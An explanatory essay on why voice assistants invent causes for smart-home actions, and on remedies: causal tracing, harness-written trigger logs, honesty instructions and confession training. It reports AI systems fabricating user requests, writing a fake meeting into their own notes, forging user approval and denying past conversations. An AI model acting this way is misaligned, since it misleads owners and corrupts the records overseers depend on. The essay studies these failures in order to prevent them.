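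The page does not mention Alexa+, and it is unclear whether the new assistant answers such questions from the same records or has a language model write the reply. In the light case, the jokes and arguing suggest that a model wrote the replies. Android Authority quotes Alexa+ referring to its "routine logs", so the model may have had access to some of the same information. That access would not help much if the model could still contradict the logs.

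The 2019 features covered only recent events, and the original announcement mentioned only the last request. Someone who comes home to a lit lamp needs an answer about something that may have happened hours earlier.

### Tracing an event back to its cause

Smart-building researchers have designed systems for this harder job. In *SmartEx*, Sadeghi, Herbold and colleagues (2024) imagine an office kitchen where the television keeps muting itself. Bob has set a rule that mutes it during meetings in a nearby room, but he does not know a meeting is taking place, so he has not connected the muting with his rule. Alice, who wants to play music over lunch, does not know about the rule. Dana, a visitor, is alone in the kitchen and has not touched anything.

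SmartEx represents the building as a network of devices, actions, rules and conditions. To explain why the television is mute, it starts at the action "mute TV" and follows the possible paths back. A rule may have fired, other software may have sent a direct command, or someone may have used the remote control. In this case, the path is:

meeting in a nearby room AND television on → Bob's rule fires → television mutes

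The system then selects which parts to tell each person. Bob knows his own rule, so he hears only that there is a meeting and the television is on. Alice also hears what the rule does. Bob prefers not to share the details with visitors, so Dana learns only that a rule of his muted the television. Each account is incomplete, but none contains an invented event.

Sadeghi and colleagues built a working version to show that the design is feasible. That does not establish how often such a system would find the right cause in an ordinary home, where devices from several companies report with varying reliability. SmartEx also covers only systems that act on explicit rules, although the researchers left room for other types. If a language model treats a remark about the dark as a request for light, the log can show the remark and the tool call, but no rule connects them.

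The privacy problem in Dana's case would be worse at home. An assistant that reports who switched on which light, and from where, lets members of a household monitor each other. SmartEx deals with this by giving some people less detail, so the person asking may not get the fact they need.

Some systems also learn habits that nobody set up as rules. In a scenario from *Cases for Explainable Software Systems* (2021), Bob is giving a party. At midnight his home switches off some lights, turns others blue, lowers the music and locks the front door, because it has learned a "bedtime mode" from his routine over the previous weeks. Although the system learned this from Bob, "you asked me to" would be a false explanation. A correct one would name the learned rule and the behaviour it came from, so the software needs to store both.

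*From Facts to Foils* (2025) proposes explanations that start from what the user expected. An owner who asks why a lamp is on usually wants to know why it is on rather than off. The expected outcome, an unlit lamp, is called the foil. The method looks for "disturbing rules", whose conditions are currently met and which keep the device from reaching or staying in the expected state. The explanation might be that the lamp would have stayed off without the sunset routine, which also tells the owner what to change.

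The same method also explains why something didn't happen. If a lamp stays off at sunset, the event log has no entry to quote, so the software can look for a rule that would have switched the lamp on and for whatever prevented it. A voice assistant could easily invent a reason here too, such as that the user had cancelled the routine.

### Storing the trigger with the action

These methods depend on someone having recorded the cause, and the labels that Amazon gives lamp makers for their reports are too vague for that. A better entry would be written by the harness at the moment of the action and would contain something like this:

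| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Action | Bedroom light on |
| Time | 8:38:04 PM |
| Trigger | Routine "Evening lights" |
| Source of the trigger | Schedule |
| Linked recording | None |
| Result | The lamp confirmed the change |

With this entry in the context, a model asked about the light can repeat a true answer. If speech had triggered the action, the link would lead to the recording. If an action was based on a remark or a hunch, the entry should label it that way, not as a request.

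The model must not fill in the trigger for a tool call. The harness should record it, because the harness can identify whether a message came from the microphone, the app, a timer or the model. If a developer adds a "reason" field for the model to complete, the model could falsely write "user request" there as easily as it says so aloud, and the invention would later appear as an official record. Project Vend showed this danger when Claudius wrote a meeting that never happened into its own notes.

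This would also have helped with coding agents that wrote a user's approval themselves. The log would show that no message had arrived from the keyboard, however the text was later labeled. It still would not explain why the model wrote the message or acted on it.

Nobody seems to have tested whether better trigger records reduce fabricated requests in generative voice assistants. The argument for better records is that even an improved model can't reliably recover a cause the software never stored.

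### Permission to say "I have no record"

When a search finds nothing, the assistant needs an acceptable way to end its answer. If the search in the light case had found nothing, the assistant could accurately have said, "I have no record of a request, and I don't know why the light came on." A builder can allow for this kind of answer in the standing instructions, and there is some evidence that such instructions work.

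Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, studied a different kind of confabulation. When users described something they had lived through and invited a reasoning model to respond in kind, 39% of its turns contained an invented personal history, with details such as pets, a working-class childhood and a recent breakup. The rate was still 22% with a plain instruction to be an assistant, so a role assigned by the researcher does not fully explain the behavior.

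Chen then added an instruction telling the model that it had no past. The share of turns with an invented history fell from 39% to 1%. An unrelated rule did not have this effect, which suggests that the content of the instruction mattered.

This is a large effect for a simple remedy, but it may not work for claims about requests. A language model has no childhood, so it can safely reject every childhood memory. A voice assistant does receive requests, so banning "you asked me to" would suppress true answers along with false ones. The instruction would have to let the assistant cite a request only if it can point to the request's log entry. To follow it, the model has to check the records and read them correctly, which Chen's model did not need to do.

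The rate also depended heavily on the conversation. In Chen's first set of material, where users wanted to rely on the model rather than find shared experiences, the model invented almost no personal history. A company that tests its assistant only with easy questions could likewise conclude that it never fabricates requests. The test needs to include lamps that came on for reasons other than a request, and owners who ask leading questions.

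An instruction may also come too late, after the assistant has already made its claim. Builders could then remove the claim from the context. In other experiments, mostly on small open models, Chen measured how far a model presented itself as the user's only support. Deleting the turns that had shifted this behaviour returned it to its earlier level. It barely recovered when those turns stayed and the conversation continued. Chen tested a stance towards the user rather than a factual claim, but Kumaran and colleagues found something similar with factual answers, which their model changed more readily when it could not see them.

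A harness could therefore answer a disputed "why?" in a fresh context that contains only the question and the log entries, but the assistant would not know what it had said before. If the owner asked why its explanation had changed, it might deny having given an earlier one, much as Alexa+ once denied having had a conversation about salmon tacos.

### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has tried to get more honest accounts through training. In December 2025, its researchers described having a model answer as usual and then, on request, write a separate report, called a confession, on whether it had followed its instructions. During training, they rewarded the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault did not reduce the reward for the original answer. A version of GPT-5 Thinking often confessed to faults that its main answer had left out, and the training made its confessions modestly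 more honest.

This is interesting for the light case because the confession is rewarded separately. If a company rewards an assistant for satisfying customers, saying "I made that up" may lower its reward in the main conversation, but saying so in a confession does not. An assistant might tell the customer that the request is in the conversation history, then report in its confession that it searched and found no such entry. The harness could use that report to withhold or correct the spoken reply.

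But a confession can cover only what the model can detect. If the context contains a faulty transcript, there is nothing for the model to confess. The same may be true if the model has treated its own earlier claim as evidence. The same model also writes the confession, so that needs checking against the log too. Training models to credit only what influenced them, as Zhou and colleagues did, has a similar limit because it doesn't test whether the input was genuine.

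### When the log itself is wrong

All of these remedies bring the assistant's account closer to the record, so none of them helps if the record is false. If the Echo mistook a line from the television for a command, the trigger field will be set to "speech" and the owner will still hear "you asked me to". The remedies may even make this false explanation more convincing, because people will have learned that the assistant's explanations are usually correct.

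In the made-up numbers from the owner's checks, the voice history has a 95% chance of containing a matching entry under each of the first two causes and a 5% chance under each of the others. If it does contain one, the probability that someone really spoke to the assistant is 70%, and the probability that the system misheard a sound is 28%. An assistant that said "you asked me to" whenever it found a matching entry would therefore still be wrong in about 30% of those cases.

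Part of the solution is for the assistant to describe its record instead of what the user did. "I have a recording from 8:38 that I understood as 'turn on the master light'. Shall I play it?" is true even if the transcript is wrong, and it lets the owner check. This requires a saved recording, which customers who care about privacy may have declined. For them, the assistant could at least say that it has only a transcript and may have misheard.

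The log could also store information that might cast doubt on a command, such as a second recogniser's transcript or whether the voice belonged to a known member of the household. Amazon's voice ID already recognises enrolled speakers, but the company warns that Alexa may not always recognise a child's voice. An unknown voice could come from a television, a guest or a household member with a cold, so the assistant should mention the doubt without treating it as proof that nobody gave the command.
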